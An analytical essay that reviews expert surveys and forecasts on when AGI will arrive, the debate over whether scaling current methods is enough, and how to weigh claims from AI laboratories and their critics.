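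Of those surveyed, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI, so the majority weren't dismissing the models. They may have been wrong about some of what was missing. Half expected that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning taken from linguistic theory, but as far as outsiders can tell, the leading models of 2026 do without these and handle most of the field's old problems well.

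### Surveys on what is missing

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to asking directly whether an idea is missing. In 2012 and 2013 they polled four groups of experts, and 170 of the 549 people they asked replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it, letting respondents choose any number of 17 options.

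About a third of respondents (32.5%) ticked methods "currently completely unknown". This doesn't show that they all thought a new method was necessary, because some might only have thought one would help. Müller and Bostrom included the list mainly to get people thinking before they gave a date, and they say the particular options don't matter much.

The rest of the list shows how hard it is to predict what is missing. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%), the three that have driven most of the progress since. Answers also varied by group, with 46% of respondents at an AGI conference choosing whole brain emulation and none of the most-cited AI authors who replied doing so.

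Müller and Bostrom also published answers from a 2006 conference that marked fifty years of AI research. The organizers asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought with a machine. Of the 89 who answered, five said people already did and 19 said they never would.

### What "current approaches" means

AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when OpenAI had only recently released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. Developers now spend more compute on reinforcement learning and other stages after pretraining than on pretraining itself. A researcher who answered "unlikely" in early 2025 because they thought bigger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough could still think so today and be optimistic about the methods of 2026.

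The phrase was ambiguous even at the time. It could mean running the same methods on more chips, or building the same kind of system with the usual yearly improvements. These readings differ greatly, because better algorithms account for nearly half of the recent growth in effective compute. On the first reading, the 76% are probably right, but few people have argued that more chips alone would be enough. Researchers mainly disagree about the second, and we can't tell how many respondents had it in mind.

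Press reports gave the question a third meaning. TechSpot said it was about adding computing power and data to current models, and Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun's view that scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI. AAAI had asked more broadly about all current approaches.

Such answers can quickly become outdated. In another AAAI result, 61.8% of those who answered on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis could count against this view because Claude is a neural network, or for it because the proof was in Lean, which is symbolic.

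A researcher can agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, and in October 2026 he put it two to three years away. No large survey since AAAI's seems to have repeated its question.

### Forecasts of the date

The most cited date is 2047. Sarma and colleagues take it from a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports 2,778 respondents. The survey was published in a journal in October 2025, but the answers are from 2023. A similar survey in 2022 gave 2060.

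Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could fully automate labour. The median answer was 2116, 69 years after the median date for machines outperforming people at every task. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Most respondents can't have had a definite picture of how AI would reach these abilities, because any such picture would have led them to give similar dates.

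The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the newest large set of forecasts, from a panel polled between April 20 and May 11. (Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.) Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must be for sale, cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

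The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Press accounts usually omit the condition that the panel agrees before 2100. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (62.5% of 80% is 50%). We estimated that date as halfway between 2050 and 2065, the 50% and 75% points.

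| Asked | Who answered | What they were dating | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's 170 experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Better than people at every task | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues' 2,778 researchers | Better than people at every task | 2047 | 24 |
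| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050 | 24 |

In the thirteen years between Müller and Bostrom's poll and the 2026 panel, the forecast distance to AGI in the last column shrank by three years, but the target also moved from a typical worker to an excellent one. The later forecast therefore covers a good deal more progress in about the same time, even though the figures appear at first to support critics of AI forecasting who say that AGI always seems to be about 25 years away.

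Forecasters on Metaculus moved their estimates much further, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that the site's questions must be possible to settle, which tends to make the target narrower and easier than most people's idea of AGI.

### The two camps

Sarma and colleagues think the central disagreement is whether scaling up today's methods will be enough for AGI. One camp, which they call "continuation and sufficiency", argues that the scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that there is no reason in principle for them to stop. It expects synthetic data to make up for a shortage of text and thinks the models are learning something general about intelligence.

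The other camp, "plateau and insufficiency", includes everyone who expects limits that scaling can't overcome. Its milder members think a few targeted improvements would be enough. Others think that the models lack basic capacities such as causal reasoning, or that fluent language doesn't require understanding.

Even the first camp expects "incremental architectural improvements along the way", plus tools and other scaffolding around the model. So hardly anyone claims that today's methods would produce AGI with only more chips. The camps disagree mainly about how big the missing ideas are and whether researchers will find them through normal research.

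Sarma and colleagues say the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps expect test scores to keep rising, so higher scores won't settle the dispute. To support the first camp, the models would have to be reliable at reasoning unlike anything in their training, at working out causes and effects, and at solving long problems with many steps. If they remain brittle after that much compute, the evidence would favor the second camp.

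That evidence may be a few years off. If spending keeps growing at its recent pace, the largest training run will cost $10 billion in a bit over three years. Getting the evidence also requires a test that can distinguish real generalization from very good interpolation between training examples, and Sarma and colleagues consider designing one an unsolved problem. Astra's results on unfamiliar games already support the first camp, but the models' poor performance at designing useful tests of AI supports the second.

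More evidence might not settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with the same training, in the same organization, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They compare the field to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic science, in which researchers don't yet share standards for what counts as evidence. That description seems fair, and it counts against the idea that someone already has the design.

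GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the review's text. The human authors directed and checked it and noticed no consistent bias, but the models were summarizing a dispute about whether the companies that made them will succeed.

### What prominent researchers say

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years, so the forecast date has slipped by about a year. A model that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis arguably meets that standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown a model that does so across several fields. Amodei expects models that are good at coding and research to build the next generation, which is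 a plan for finding a design.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". A month later he wrote that systems pointing toward AGI were "coming into view". In August he told CNBC that AGI wasn't a very useful term, and in October he announced the goal of building an automated AI researcher.

Hassabis was at first more cautious than either of them. In March 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away. His latest estimate is two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

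LeCun's view has barely changed. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. In early 2025 he told the news agency AFP that scaling up language models wouldn't produce it, and he said much the same in Paris in September 2026. His 2024 estimate overlapped with the one Hassabis gave a few months later, so they disagreed more about how to reach human-level AI than about when it would arrive.

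Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, was for years one of the strongest believers in scaling. In November 2025, by then head of the startup Safe Superintelligence, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

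Richard Sutton thinks a design is still missing, though he is about as committed to computation as anyone in the field. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often quote, he argued that general methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. But he told Patel in September 2025 that language models are the wrong starting point.

Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, said in late 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed the five projects with a trillion times more compute, moved his AGI forecast from roughly 2027 to 2030 during 2025, then moved it earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026). His group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened its forecasts slightly further.

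Several of these people criticise today's methods, yet most of their dates for AGI fall well before 2050, the median forecast of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Part of the difference comes from the institute's strict definition of AGI. The rest may arise because people who spend their lives trying to build AGI expect it sooner, whichever method they favour.

### How much the answers are worth

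The obvious reason to doubt predictions of imminent AGI is that, as Fortune notes, they help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into hardware and energy. Sarma and colleagues treat the spending as a fairly robust sign of what the industry believes, but warn that this evidence is partly circular, because the companies making the boldest forecasts are often the ones spending the most. A company might also spend heavily without expecting AGI soon, because it would be a disaster if a rival got there first.

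Critics have interests too. LeCun raised more than a billion dollars for his alternative, and Sutskever's company depends on research mattering more than size. Academics mostly can't afford large training runs, so they have some reason to hope that such runs aren't the answer. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 82% of academics but only 58% of industry researchers thought that private companies had too much influence on the field. None of this shows that anyone is insincere, but it limits what we can learn from counting researchers' opinions.

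Interested parties also produce some of the evidence. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score on it.

Forecasters of AGI get almost no feedback, because AGI hasn't arrived. Most of the older predictions we can check are bad. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had working programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles by search, and he thought the rest would come from extending them. Ordinary researchers were more cautious. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists around 1972, only 1% expected adult human-level intelligence within ten years, and the most common answer was more than fifty years.

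Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that takes steady work from progress that takes new insight. They analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and couldn't tell experts' forecasts apart from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had already failed.

Lately experts have underestimated AI progress instead, at least on things we can measure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they weren't answering carelessly. A quarter of them gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved about a year later.

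The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another inaccurate forecast, on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but results published soon after the survey closed were far higher. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's benchmark. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

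The recent advances that surprised experts have nearly all been on clear, checkable problems. They are good evidence that experts underestimate how fast AI improves once somebody can score the work, but much weaker evidence about work that nobody knows how to score. AGI may also come sooner than the experts say, but Simon's generation overestimated progress by treating success on clear, checkable problems as a sign that everything else was close.

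### Reading a claim that "we know how to build AGI"

It helps to first ask what "AGI" means in a claim like Altman's. "As we have traditionally understood it" could mean the standard in OpenAI's Charter, or a looser one that Astra may already meet. If the speaker won't say which, the claim can come true without anything new happening.

"Know how" is even vaguer. It can mean having a recipe, or having a research programme that the speaker expects to succeed. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the plan would still reach AGI if the company kept all its chips and engineers but its researchers stopped having new ideas tomorrow. Shor's algorithm would by now pass a similar test fairly well. OpenAI's plan probably wouldn't, because it depends heavily on an automated researcher to find better methods.

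A company with a recipe for AGI should be able to describe the training run, including how it would score work that no program can check, and estimate how much compute it needs. It can give that estimate, and predict what a model trained with a tenth of that compute will be able to do, without publishing the details. A prediction specific enough to be proved wrong within a year is better evidence than the speaker's confidence.

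Outsiders shouldn't entirely dismiss claims from people inside AI laboratories, who see unreleased models and results. A claim deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a company leader says that a favoured method has stalled, or when rivals abandon their different approaches for the same design.

The claim that nobody knows how to build AGI should also be testable. Critics should be able to name something that today's methods will be unable to do by a specific date. Most of those who made such predictions before 2026 about unfamiliar games or famous conjectures have had to revise them.
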